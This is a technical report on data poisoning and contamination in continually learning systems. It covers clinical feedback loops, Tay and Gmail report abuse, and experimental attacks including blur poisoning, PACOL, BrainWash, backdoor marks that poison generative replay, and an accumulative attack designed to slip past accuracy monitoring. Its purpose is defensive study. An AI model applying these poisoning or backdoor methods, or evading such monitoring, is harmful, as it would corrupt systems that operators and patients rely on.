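# Data poisoning in continually learning systems, and limiting which inputs they may learn from

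## How continually learning systems take in data, and how that data goes bad

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes those numbers until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Traditionally, training stops before release, and the model stays the same afterward. In continual learning, training continues after deployment as new data arrives. Engineers want this because a fixed model gets worse as conditions change, such as when sensors age, seasons change, or customers start buying different things.

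A team can clean and label its training set before release, but afterwards new examples arrive over time as a data stream. Much of this stream is unmonitored input, which no person or independent test has checked before the model trains on it. Some of it will be contamination, data that misrepresents what the system should learn. A sensor may have failed, the model's own mistakes may have been reused as training examples, or someone may have supplied bad data to make the model go wrong. The amount of harm depends first on when the model learns and which data it learns from.

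### When the weights change

The simplest case is a model whose weights are fixed at release. A strange input may cause a wrong answer, but it doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't affect the next user. Some developers, however, save the inputs a deployed model receives and train a successor on them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from learning during deployment because it doesn't improve the running system. For a defender, the difference is mostly delay, since bad data in the logs still reaches a later model.

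Periodic retraining puts that practice on a schedule. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that companies tend to retrain the entire network from scratch on all their data, despite the expense. The cycle can be short. *Lambda Learner* (2020) puts the time to prepare a new batch of data and retrain on it at 8 to 24 hours. The weights do not change between releases, so somebody could test the new version before it replaces the old one.

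Online learning shortens or removes that moment. The model updates as each example arrives, usually training on each one only once. *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (2022) notes that large production systems only approximate this, since they process examples in small batches and only roughly in order of time. They still update quickly. For example, the recommendation system in *Monolith* (2022) trains on a log of user actions and copies the changed parameters to the live model at intervals of minutes.

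In test-time adaptation, a model learns from the same inputs it is making predictions on. It receives a batch of unlabeled inputs, makes its predictions, and adjusts some of its weights before the next batch. Without labels, it needs a substitute goal. A common one is low entropy, which means putting nearly all the probability on one answer. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) explains that sharpening predictions this way helps because many changes in conditions make a model less confident without changing which answer it ranks first. When the first-ranked answer is wrong, the same procedure makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

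Test-time adaptation also removes the separation between users that a fixed model provides. On a shared service, one customer's queries alter the model that answers everyone else. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) investigates this risk. Many such systems also rescale their internal signals using averages over the current batch, so a bad input can disturb the answers to other inputs in the batch before any weight has changed.

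### One bad example, step by step

The most basic online learner is online gradient descent, which Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) analyse in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*. At each step it applies one rule:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, x_t, y_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model's weights at step $t$, $x_t$ is the input that has just arrived, and $y_t$ is its label, the supposedly correct answer. The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is on that example. Its gradient $\nabla \ell$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the formula subtracts it, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the change. The formula has no term for where the example came from or whether its label is correct.

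Suppose a model with one weight predicts $\theta x$, the right answer is always $2x$, and the model has already learned $\theta = 2$. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is $(\theta x - y)x$, and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1. A faulty record then arrives with $x = 1$ and $y = -3$. The gradient is 5, so the weight drops from 2 to 1.5. The next user, who had nothing to do with the faulty record, enters a valid input of $x = 10$ and gets 15 instead of 20.

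Later clean data repairs some of this. Each clean example with $x = 1$ closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so it takes 22 of them to bring the error below a tenth of its original size. But an example changes only the weights whose inputs are nonzero, because each weight's gradient is proportional to its input. Suppose the model has a second weight, multiplied by an input that is 1 at night and 0 by day. If the faulty record came in at night, a month of clean daytime data would not undo its effect on that weight. Real networks share their weights across situations much more than this, which makes the damage harder to trace.

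Deleting a bad example from the data does not undo its effect on an online learner, because the example has already changed the model's weights and every later update has built on that change. The remedy is rollback, which means restoring an earlier saved version and losing whatever the model has properly learned since. If a model is instead retrained from scratch, an engineer can delete the example and the next version will be trained without it.

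### Forgetting

Clean data can also do damage. When a network learns one task, meaning one batch or stage of training data in the stream, and then trains only on the next, the new gradients pull its weights towards the new task and away from the values that served the old one. The resulting loss of performance on the old task is called forgetting, or "catastrophic forgetting" in much of the literature, because in neural networks it tends to be fast and severe. Van de Ven and colleagues explain that a network that forgets when it meets two tasks in sequence can often learn both if their examples arrive mixed together, so limited capacity is not always the cause.

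Researchers describe the difficulty of continual learning as a trade-off between stability (keeping old knowledge) and plasticity (acquiring new knowledge). An average score across tasks can hide this trade-off. A model that scores 0% on the old task and 100% on the new one has the same average as a model that still scores 100% on the old task but learned nothing new and scores 0% on the new one.

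The trade-off between learning new material and retaining old material can be slight. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that a language model with spare capacity could learn new material with almost no forgetting if training also penalised changes in its predictions on old material. Small models that had already been trained close to saturation could not. Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting but required many more training steps.

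Three remedies come up throughout the literature on poisoning:

- **Elastic weight consolidation** makes important weights harder to move. While the network learns task B, the method of Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, adds the penalty $\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i (\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$ to the loss, where $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after task A, $F_i$ estimates how much task A depends on it, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. On a version of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, *From Weights to Features* (2026) reports that the method kept about 97% of acquired knowledge but had the lowest plasticity of the methods compared.
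- **Learning without forgetting** protects the model's answers and leaves the individual weights free. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, first record how the old model responds to each new image, then train the updated model to learn the new task while still giving those responses. No old data is necessary, but the protection is only as good as the new images are as stand-ins for the old ones.
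- **Replay** mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into new training. The new examples supply plasticity and the old ones stability, as *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) puts it. Language models can write their own replay examples, and Marek and colleagues found these about as good as the original data.

None of these methods defends against bad data, because they preserve whatever the model has learned, true or false. A penalty holds contaminated weights in place as firmly as sound ones, and once a bad example enters a replay store, the model trains on it repeatedly. These methods also don't reliably protect old knowledge from a new attack. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, found that a stronger anti-forgetting term reduced the harm poisoning did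 to later tasks but increased the harm to earlier ones. They also note that, at the extreme, a model whose weights never change is immune.

### Accidents and attacks

Accidental contamination typically comes from a miscalibrated sensor, a mislabelled file, or a feedback loop in which the model trains on its own errors. Deliberate contamination is called poisoning. Drift, by contrast, is a real change over time in the conditions that the data describes, and the system ought to learn it. Much of the practical problem is telling drift from contamination, because both make new data differ from earlier data.

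The update rule treats accidental and malicious bad data the same way. Pawlak and colleagues poisoned their networks with ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, that a faulty camera could also produce. Intent still matters because an attacker, unlike a broken sensor, may study the defence and adapt to it. A filter that catches past sensor faults may therefore still fail against an attacker. Much of the security literature covers only attacks. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), explicitly excludes non-adversarial flaws from its catalogue of attacks, so someone who relies on that catalogue alone will miss problems such as a dirty sensor.

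Poisoning comes in several kinds, which differ in what the attacker is after and in how easily an operator would notice.

General degradation makes the model perform worse on all kinds of inputs. NIST classifies it under "availability", since a model that is wrong often enough is no longer usable. Ordinary monitoring is more likely to catch this than other kinds of poisoning, provided the operator has trustworthy data to measure accuracy against.

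Targeted poisoning aims to make a model fail on a few chosen inputs. The model might misread one particular vehicle but handle all other traffic normally, so its overall accuracy would barely change.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present in the input, so tests without the trigger can miss it. NIST notes that this is the only class of attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data, to plant the behaviour, and the input during use, to show the trigger. That requirement does little to protect a system that learns from its own users, because the same person can often do both.

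Whether poisoning is a realistic danger to a given system depends heavily on the threat model, which states what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Wang and colleagues analyse an attacker who sees the entire clean stream in advance, can insert a limited number of examples anywhere in it, and cares only about the final model. They also consider a weaker attacker who knows the stream only up to the present, can insert examples only at fixed positions, and wants the model to make errors throughout the stream. Su and colleagues assume the attacker is a customer of a shared service who knows the model's original weights but not its current ones, cannot see anyone else's queries, and supplies only part of the traffic. In Pawlak and colleagues' experiments, the attacker controls the data for a single task and does not tamper with the model itself.

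A supplier's claim that a system "resists poisoning" means little unless the supplier specifies what kind of attacker it assumes. Researchers disagree about how strong that attacker should be. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, so the defence cannot rely on secrecy. Su and colleagues object that such assumptions can exaggerate the risk. Both points are fair. The well-informed attacker is the right one to design against, while a more constrained attacker better represents what an ordinary customer could do today.

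### Three limits that people confuse

"The system only works within its approved range" can mean at least three things. The first is a limit on the inputs the system may act on, such as a rule against flying a drone in fog. The second is a limit on the inputs it may learn from, which this report calls a distribution boundary. Wang and colleagues write this boundary as a feasible set, where the learner updates the model on examples inside the set and discards those outside it. The third is a limit on how far an update may change the model, such as a cap on the size of each step or a rule that pulls some weights back to their original values.

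A drone with a dirty lens shows why the first two must be separate. If mud smears the camera shortly after take-off, the flight software still has to use the picture, perhaps more slowly and with more weight on other sensors, because ignoring every smeared frame would leave the aircraft blind when it needs to land. But learning from those frames can entrench mistakes, because they are unlabelled and the model would be training on its own guesses, which are less reliable than usual. Once the ground crew wipes the lens, the model would also be adapted to a condition that no longer exists.

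The closest experimental evidence comes from Pawlak and colleagues, who trained a network on corrupted images. Training on one badly corrupted task could lower accuracy on tasks the network had learned from clean images. The mildest corruption had almost no effect, so a boundary need not reject every slightly smudged image. Testing the updated model on spare frames from the same flight would be a poor safeguard, since those frames have the same mud in them.

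A cap on each update also cannot replace a limit on inputs. A camera that takes 30 frames a second delivers 18,000 of them in a ten-minute flight. If each frame can move the weights by at most $\delta$, and the smear makes every frame push them in the same direction, the total movement can reach $18{,}000\,\delta$. A limit on inputs cannot replace the cap either, because an attacker can choose examples that the limit allows and still push the model steadily in one direction.

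The lens might be scratched rather than muddy. The images could look much the same, but a scratch is permanent, and the drone would perform worse if it never learned to see through it. A single frame can't show which it is, though a maintenance record or a second camera might. Until the cause is known, the drone can adapt a temporary copy of its model during the flight and discard the copy on landing. This lets it cope with the distortion without carrying the adaptation into the next flight.

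## Finding where unchecked data enters the system

An engineer can list the routes into training by working backwards from the job that updates the model's weights. The engineer finds which files, tables and feeds the job reads, then traces the contents of each back to a person, an instrument or another company. A design diagram is a poor substitute because it shows the data the team meant to use, while old scripts and manual corrections may feed the same tables.

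For each route, the engineer needs to know who can write to it, who checks it, and how soon it changes the model. Those who can write to it include anyone or anything that influences the data indirectly. Only hospital staff may be able to edit a patient's record, but a loose blood pressure cuff or an outside laboratory also affects what they enter. A check has to be independent of the thing it checks. Software that confirms a temperature field holds a number doesn't show whether the thermometer is accurate. The delay before the model changes is the time anyone has to notice a problem, which may be weeks with monthly retraining and only minutes with a fast online learner.

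New data can be checked even when it reaches training quickly. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes VIOLA-AI, a system in which radiologists label and correct new scans before the model retrains on them in near real time.

### Six kinds of route

Sensors and the software behind them are the obvious route for unchecked data. Besides dirty lenses and badly calibrated probes, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, also lists missing values, wrong formats and corrupted data. Some of these come from bugs in the software that carries data from collection to training, so whoever maintains that software can, in effect, add or change data on every route that passes through it.

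User behaviour includes clicks, purchases and viewing time. People don't usually think they are labelling training data when they click, and a click can come from interest, an accident or an automated script. Anyone with an account can add data this way, and nobody can realistically review each click.

User reports and ratings are deliberate judgments, such as marking an email as spam or rating a chatbot's answer. In *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*, Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) call this feedback vital to the shared filters of services such as Yahoo! Mail and Gmail, but note that most users supply very little of it. Somebody who files thousands of reports can therefore outweigh many ordinary users unless the operator limits each account's influence.

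Automatic labels, such as "this patient died within five days", come from applying a rule to other records. They are tempting because, as Naveed and colleagues point out, the true answers are often unavailable while a system is running. The rule's author can influence these labels, and so can anyone who makes entries in the records it uses.

Outside suppliers provide data such as maps, laboratory results and labelled images. A supplier can change a unit or a definition without telling its customers, and anyone who can contaminate the supplier's own sources can influence the model through that supplier.

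The model's own outputs are easier to miss, because the logs show no outside source. Sometimes the model trains directly on its own guesses. Its predictions can also affect the data in subtler, indirect ways, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) sorts into several types. A prediction can determine which data exists. For example, a lender only finds out whether the applicants it approved repay their loans. A prediction can also prompt people to change their behaviour to get a better decision, or change the outcome it predicted, which is the form medical researchers have studied in most detail.

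### Ordinary faults in medical records

Medical records contain doctors' opinions as well as patients' conditions. If a doctor suspects an infection and orders a test, a model can learn to rely on the order instead of the patient's condition. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) gives an example from an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The evaluators measured its AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who goes on to have the condition above a random patient who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 when the evaluators excluded predictions made after there were signs that staff had begun planning treatment. Doctors' decisions therefore belong in an inventory of routes into the system, because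 they affect the model's inputs even if nobody asked the doctors to label anything.

Data also goes missing or arrives late. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation. The systems' risk estimates became less reliable after release, and this decline was more closely associated with changes in the availability and timing of data than with changes in the patients. Missing and delayed inputs also gave earlier warning than outcomes did, because outcomes took time to be recorded. The study is evidence that input routes deteriorate in normal use, but it excluded systems that were being retrained, so it does not show what happens when a model learns from the affected data.

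### Clinical feedback loops

A medical record can mislead a model even when every entry is true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns that a patient's blood pressure will fall dangerously within six hours. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the pressure does not fall. The record now shows a dangerous pattern followed by no fall in pressure, but not what would have happened without treatment, so a model that retrains on it learns that the warning was a false alarm.

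*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) calls this a label inversion and simulates it using data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In the main retraining experiment, a model predicted deaths after admission to intensive care. The researchers divided the records into ten periods of equal length, trained the model on one period, and simulated its use in the next by relabeling some correctly predicted deaths as survivals. Then they retrained the model and repeated the process.

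Even when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one round of retraining left the model with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.82 when the model had no influence on care. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly clears, was 0.27 instead of 0.44, which means 73 false alarms per 100 survivors instead of 56. The decline levelled off after two or three rounds. According to HealthDay (2023), the version published in a medical journal that year reported a 9 to 39% loss of specificity.

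Some of that damage came from neglect rather than successful treatment. The simulation assumed that staff would neglect some patients whom the model had cleared, turning 1% of correct all-clears into deaths. The researchers set the model to catch 90% of deaths, so among 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would die, it would correctly warn about 90. Treatment would change 5% of those records, or four or five. With a specificity of 0.44, the model would also clear 396 of the 900 survivors, and neglect would change 1% of those records, or about four. At this setting, roughly half the changed records would come from neglect.

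The contamination can also spread to models that have never been used. In a second experiment, Vaid and colleagues simulated a model whose warnings helped prevent kidney injury and some of the resulting deaths. A new mortality model trained on the resulting records had a specificity of 0.58 instead of 0.63, even when only 5% of the warnings worked. An inventory for one model therefore has to include the other models whose advice staff follow.

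The loop can also have the opposite effect and make a wrong prediction come true. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a hospital that offers an artificial lung machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a transplant patient's chance at 9%, the hospital withholds the machine, and the patient dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts a zero chance of survival for similar patients.

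In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this reverse loop on 31,269 intensive care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. They set the model to initially predict death for 20% of the patients who would survive. Whenever a simulated clinician trusted one of these false alarms, the simulation changed the patient's recorded outcome from survival to death, to represent a patient who received palliative care instead of treatment. When clinicians always trusted the model, the false alarm rate kept rising over successive updates. In one test, AUROC stayed steady throughout because the model still ranked patients in much the same order while its cutoff moved.

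In another test, a model updated every year did worse under the loop than one trained on records from 1996 and 1997 and never updated, but it did better without the loop. Among the update methods, a single training step on only the newest batch raised false alarms the most, while methods that kept the original training data raised them the least. The original records predate the model, so its predictions could not have affected them.

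These results are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Among 1,000 patients with 900 survivors, a 20% error rate and complete trust from clinicians would add 180 false deaths to the 100 real ones. A hospital would surely notice its recorded death rate nearly tripling. Adam and colleagues call their analysis a worst case, and found that more sceptical clinicians slowed the rise considerably.

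The two simulations gave different results on whether deleting suspect records solves the problem. Adam and colleagues found that dropping every patient the model had flagged worked almost as well as knowing exactly which labels were false. Vaid and colleagues found that removing patients whose care the model had influenced did not fully restore specificity. One likely reason is that only flagged patients could have false labels in the first simulation, whereas in the second, neglect also changed the records of patients the model had cleared.

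### Measuring the loop in working hospitals

Both simulations use real records but rely on assumptions about how staff respond. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) examines the question for CHARTwatch, an alert system in clinical use. The study compares retraining on all outcomes with retraining after removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome. It considers several rates at which alerts might prevent harm, and treats 10% as the closest match to CHARTwatch's actual performance. If Vaid and colleagues define that rate the same way, 10% is twice the lowest rate at which they saw a sharp decline.

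Those patients include both people whom treatment saved and people who were never in danger. Removing them all prevents the model from learning from its genuine false alarms. To tell the two groups apart, a hospital at least has to record whether staff acted on each alert, and even then it can't be sure what would have happened to a particular patient without treatment.

Random assignment avoids this problem for groups of patients. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that when a trial randomly assigns an intervention, the untreated group gives an unbiased measure of the model's performance. They also show that simply averaging in the results from treated patients can lead a hospital to choose the worse of two models, and they propose reweighting those patients' data to remove the bias. Many hospitals, however, treat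 everyone above a fixed risk score, which leaves no comparable untreated patients and rules out the usual statistical corrections.

Another option is to hide the model's output for a few randomly chosen patients. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* notes that this gives accurate estimates but becomes ethically harder once staff rely on the tool, because patients without it may get worse care. Where such a trial is acceptable, data from these patients could also supply a trusted reference set of checked examples, which the team keeps apart from the data stream and uses to test data and updates.

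Without such a comparison, accuracy on the ward is a poor guide to whether a model helps or harms patients. A model will look wrong if its use prevents the outcomes it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can also stay accurate after release even while its use harms patients.

### Deliberate contamination

The most famous example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot released on Twitter in 2016 that soon began posting offensive messages. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

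People often cite Tay as a case of poisoning on thin evidence. Users could ask Tay to "repeat after me", and a bot can copy a sentence back without learning anything. PCWorld reported that many people believed Tay also absorbed the phrases it repeated, but that Microsoft's Peter Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Some of Tay's other replies were so alike that journalists suspected Microsoft had scripted them. The offensive output may therefore have been a mixture of copying and learning, in proportions we can't determine from these accounts. Removing the repeat command stops the copying, but undoing what a model has learned requires a rollback.

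Google's account of attacks on Gmail is better evidence of attempted poisoning. Bursztein writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead the filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but Bursztein does not say whether any of them worked. Microsoft had already sued an alleged spammer in 2010 over fake accounts that marked messages as "not spam" in Hotmail (Virus Bulletin, *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter*, 2010).

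Attackers can also use reports to harm someone else. Bursztein describes how users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to push CNN's app down the app store rankings. Each rating came through the ordinary form, so access controls on the database would not have stopped them.

These incidents show that people will abuse a feedback route when they have something to gain, but not how often, because undetected contamination goes unreported. Tay's failure was public and offensive, whereas a spam filter that lets through slightly more junk might never attract attention. The four Gmail attempts are only the ones Google noticed, and it may have missed others. Similarly, a team's clean incident log is little evidence that a route is clean if nobody checks that route.

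### An example inventory

The table below covers an imaginary hospital model that predicts which ward patients will need intensive care. It retrains every month and adjusts its alert threshold every night, using false alarms that staff report by pressing a button. The button deserves attention first, because anyone on the ward can press it, nobody reviews the reports, and the model changes the same night. The records of treated patients come next, because they need a new field recording whether staff acted on the alert, and the hospital cannot reliably fill that in later.

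| Route | Who can write to it | Who checks it | How soon it changes the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors: bedside monitors | Nurses who attach the sensors; the device's software | Software rejects impossible values, but nobody looks for plausible errors | Next monthly retraining |
| User behaviour: which tests doctors order, and when | Doctors; whoever edits the standard order forms | Nobody | Next monthly retraining |
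| User reports: the "false alarm" button | Anyone logged in on the ward | Nobody | The same night |
| Automatic labels: "moved to intensive care within 24 hours" | Staff who enter transfers; the author of the rule | An analyst compares 50 cases with the full notes every three months | Next monthly retraining, often before the analyst's check |
| Outside supplier: blood results from a contract laboratory | The laboratory's staff, machines and software | The laboratory tests its machines; the hospital checks only the units | Next monthly retraining |
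| The model's own outputs: outcomes of patients treated after an alert | The model, through the staff who follow it | Nobody, until staff record whether they acted | Next monthly retraining |
| Another model's outputs: outcomes changed by a separate sepsis alert | That model's supplier; the staff who follow it | Nobody | Next monthly retraining |

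## Measuring what bad data does to a continually trained network

To measure the effect of bad data, researchers train the same network twice, once on clean data and once with some of that data altered, then compare the two versions' accuracy on clean test images. In continual learning, they compare accuracy on the task with altered data and on the tasks learned before and after it.

### Blurring a single task

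Pawlak and colleagues studied a weak attacker, who supplies the data for one task, sees neither the model nor any other task, and only applies standard image corruptions such as blur. They split CIFAR-100, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 classes, into six tasks, the first with 50 classes and the others with 10 each. They then trained a network on the tasks in order, using the method "learning without forgetting" and no stored images. In the main experiment, the attacker blurred every image in the fourth task and left the labels correct.

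After all six tasks, average accuracy was 39.1% with the blur and 48.8% without it. Accuracy on the blurred task fell from 61.7% to 45.5%, while accuracy on the two later tasks fell only from 69.7% to 68.6%. Accuracy on the three earlier tasks must therefore have fallen from about 31% to about 17%, although the attacker never touched their data.

The researchers also trained a network on all 100 classes at once, with the same ten classes blurred. Average accuracy fell by about as much, from 68.1% to 57.4%, but nearly all the damage was in the blurred classes, which dropped from 71% to 1%. The other classes did slightly better than before.

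The difference comes from what else the network trains on at the same time. In joint training, sharp images of the other 90 classes keep correcting the weights, which protects those classes. Blur also becomes a reliable sign of the ten altered classes, which is probably why the network almost never recognises a sharp image of one of them. In sequential training, the network trains on the blurred task alone, so its weights shift to suit blurred images, with no sharp images of older classes to correct them. Learning without forgetting probably helps little because it preserves only the old model's responses to blurred images.

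The attack lowered average accuracy less with elastic weight consolidation, from 33.9% to 32.9%. But that network scored only about 18% on the earlier tasks even without an attack, so its accuracy on them had little room to fall. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and slightly larger pictures, accuracy with learning without forgetting fell from 41.3% to 29.7%.

### False cues

Blurring only five of the task's ten classes did almost as much damage, with a final accuracy of 39.9%, but more of it fell on later tasks, where accuracy dropped by 7.4 points instead of 1.1. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes and two per task, blurring one class in a task did more harm than blurring both. Final accuracy was 60.5% on clean data, 57.8% with both classes blurred, and 46.0% with only one blurred.

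Pawlak and colleagues suggest that the network learns a false cue. When only one of two classes is blurred, checking for blur is the easiest way to tell them apart in training, whereas the network still has to learn their shapes if both are blurred. The blur rule fails on sharp test images. The mistakes on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation, since the network almost never chose the blurred class and chose its sharp partner far too often. The researchers suspect that the rule also hampers the learning of later tasks, but the experiments don't isolate the cause of that harm.

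The attack works only if the attacker corrupts nearly all images in the affected classes. Altering 80% of them did much less harm than altering all of them, and when the share was well below 90%, even the strongest corruption had a negligible effect. Presumably a modest number of sharp images is enough to keep the network from relying on the cue. Mixing five kinds of corruption also did less overall harm than using one.

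The 90% requirement is less reassuring for a continual stream, where one supplier or camera can easily provide a whole batch, than for a large, fixed training set, where one supplier rarely provides that much of the data. Even without an attacker, a lens that stays out of focus throughout a collection period would blur the entire task. The half-blurred case could arise at a depot with two cameras if the faulty one mostly photographs trucks and the other mostly cars.

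### Attackers who know the model or its past

Earlier research mostly assumed a better-informed attacker. *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives the attacker the current model and the data for every task. The attacker tries to make the model forget one chosen task while everything else appears normal. To do this, the attacker trains a second network to add noise to the new task's images. The training simulates the victim's next updates on a copy of the model, measures the copy's error on the target task, and adjusts the noise to increase that error. A penalty on changes in the copy's answers to other tasks helps confine the damage to the target task.

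Han and colleagues tested this attack on permuted MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are rearranged in a different fixed order for each of five tasks. With elastic weight consolidation, accuracy on the first task fell from 90.3% to 60.1%, while accuracy on the other four stayed above 93%. Random noise reduced first-task accuracy only to 86.6%, so the design of the noise mattered. The attack was much weaker on split MNIST, where each task contains different digits. Accuracy on the first task fell from 43.2% to 38.3%, and accuracy on the other tasks rose and fell unpredictably. They explain that digits such as 1 and 7 share strokes, so an attack on one task also disturbs weights that other tasks use.

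Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, started from a cruder method called label flipping. The attacker takes examples of an old task, gives them wrong labels, and slips them into the data for a new task. This works well, but a picture of an old class with a wrong label is fairly easy to spot. Their own attack, PACOL, makes small changes to new images and keeps the correct labels. It chooses the changes $\delta$ so that

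$$\nabla \ell(\theta, x_{\text{new}} + \delta, y_{\text{new}}) \approx \nabla \ell(\theta, x_{\text{old}}, y_{\text{wrong}})$$

The left side is the gradient from a correctly labelled new example, and the right side is the gradient from a mislabelled old one. Gradient descent changes the weights using only the gradient, so two examples with similar gradients have similar effects, even if they look very different to a person.

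The attacker targeted the first of five tasks and poisoned the last two. On split MNIST, with a network that used generated replay examples, poisoning 1% of the training data with PACOL reduced accuracy on the first task from 87% to 72%. Label flipping at the same rate reduced it to 23%, but PACOL was harder to detect. In a test on rotated digits, one simple filter at its most aggressive setting caught 98% of the flipped examples but only 8% of PACOL's. PACOL had much less effect on CIFAR-10 photographs, where poisoning 3% of the data reduced accuracy on the first task from 78% to between 75% and 76%.

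Keeping the model secret gave little protection in the split MNIST test. Accuracy fell to 71.9% when the attacker had the weights and to 72.5% when the attacker knew neither the weights nor the network's design. In the second case, the attacker trained a substitute model on examples similar to the old task's data. A company whose old task used ordinary street scenes can't prevent anyone from collecting similar ones.

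*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs the model's weights and the newest task's data, but no old data. The attacker first creates stand-ins for the old data by adjusting images until the model assigns them to an old class with high confidence. The attacker then adds noise to the new images, chosen so that training on them makes the model as wrong as possible on the stand-ins. The attack worked as well with stand-ins as with real old images.

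Abbasi and colleagues measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks since the network first learned them. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, a network trained with elastic weight consolidation forgot 5.2 points on clean data, 12.2 with random noise, and 29.1 with the designed noise. The designed noise also cut accuracy on the new task from 68% to 26%. A more cautious version, which tried to preserve that accuracy, left it at 42% and caused 24.7 points of forgetting. An operator who expected 68% would notice either attack, but may have no expected figure for a genuinely new task.

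These numbers are for heavy noise, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.1, the designed noise caused 12.6 points of forgetting, and random noise caused no more than clean data did. The results also varied between learning methods. With one newer method, the reckless attack caused 30 points of forgetting, but the cautious one caused only 6. Increasing the penalty on weight changes was a poor defence because it weakened the attack only slightly and considerably reduced the network's overall accuracy.

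### Replay that fails after the task is over

Some systems can't store old data, so they train a second model, called a generator, to produce imitations of the data and replay the imitations instead. *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* (Kang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) describes a way to poison the generator so that the harm appears only after the next task begins.

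The attacker mislabels some images in the current task and adds a faint mark to each. The mark depends on the image, so no two marks are the same. This gives the classifier a backdoor, but it still classifies clean images correctly, so accuracy on the current task looks normal.

The generator trains on the same data and reproduces the wrong labels, but it has limited capacity and doesn't reproduce these variable marks well. When the next task begins, the classifier trains on generated images that have wrong labels and mostly lack the marks, so it learns to misclassify ordinary images of the old task. By then, the operator has discarded the original data and can't easily find out what went wrong.

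Kang and colleagues tested the explanation by measuring how often the marks survived in generated images. When 90% of the training images had an image-dependent mark, only about 40% of the generated images did. A fixed white square in the corner almost always survived. Storing exact copies of the training images would also preserve the marks, so the model would not forget in this way, though it would still have a backdoor.

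On split MNIST, the attacker mislabelled and marked 25% of the images and marked another 15% without changing their labels. Accuracy on the current task stayed near 100%, but accuracy on past tasks fell to around 25%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on past tasks fell to zero, the same as with no replay. Filtering the generated images for outliers helped only a little, and accuracy on past tasks in split MNIST still fell below 50%.

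It is less clear how much poison the attack needs. With 5% of images mislabelled and another 5% only marked, accuracy on past tasks in split MNIST stayed above 70% in one experiment but fell to 35% in another, even though the attacker's substitute classifier in the second had a different design from the victim's. A defender therefore shouldn't treat 5% as a safe level.

### Small changes that accumulate

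An operator who monitors accuracy can stop training when it begins to fall. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack designed to get around this. The attacker first alters many batches in ways that leave accuracy nearly unchanged but make the model fragile. One further update then does most of the damage.

The following approximation shows how this is possible. If the model takes one small step on a new batch, its loss on test data becomes roughly

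$$\ell_{\text{test}}(\theta_{t+1}) \approx \ell_{\text{test}}(\theta_t) - \eta \, \nabla \ell_{\text{test}}(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla \ell_{\text{batch}}(\theta_t)$$

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, as they usually do when the batch resembles the test data. Learning from the batch then also reduces the test loss. The attacker moves the weights to where the dot product is strongly negative, so that learning from the final batch, which can even be clean, improves the model on that batch but makes it worse on everything else.

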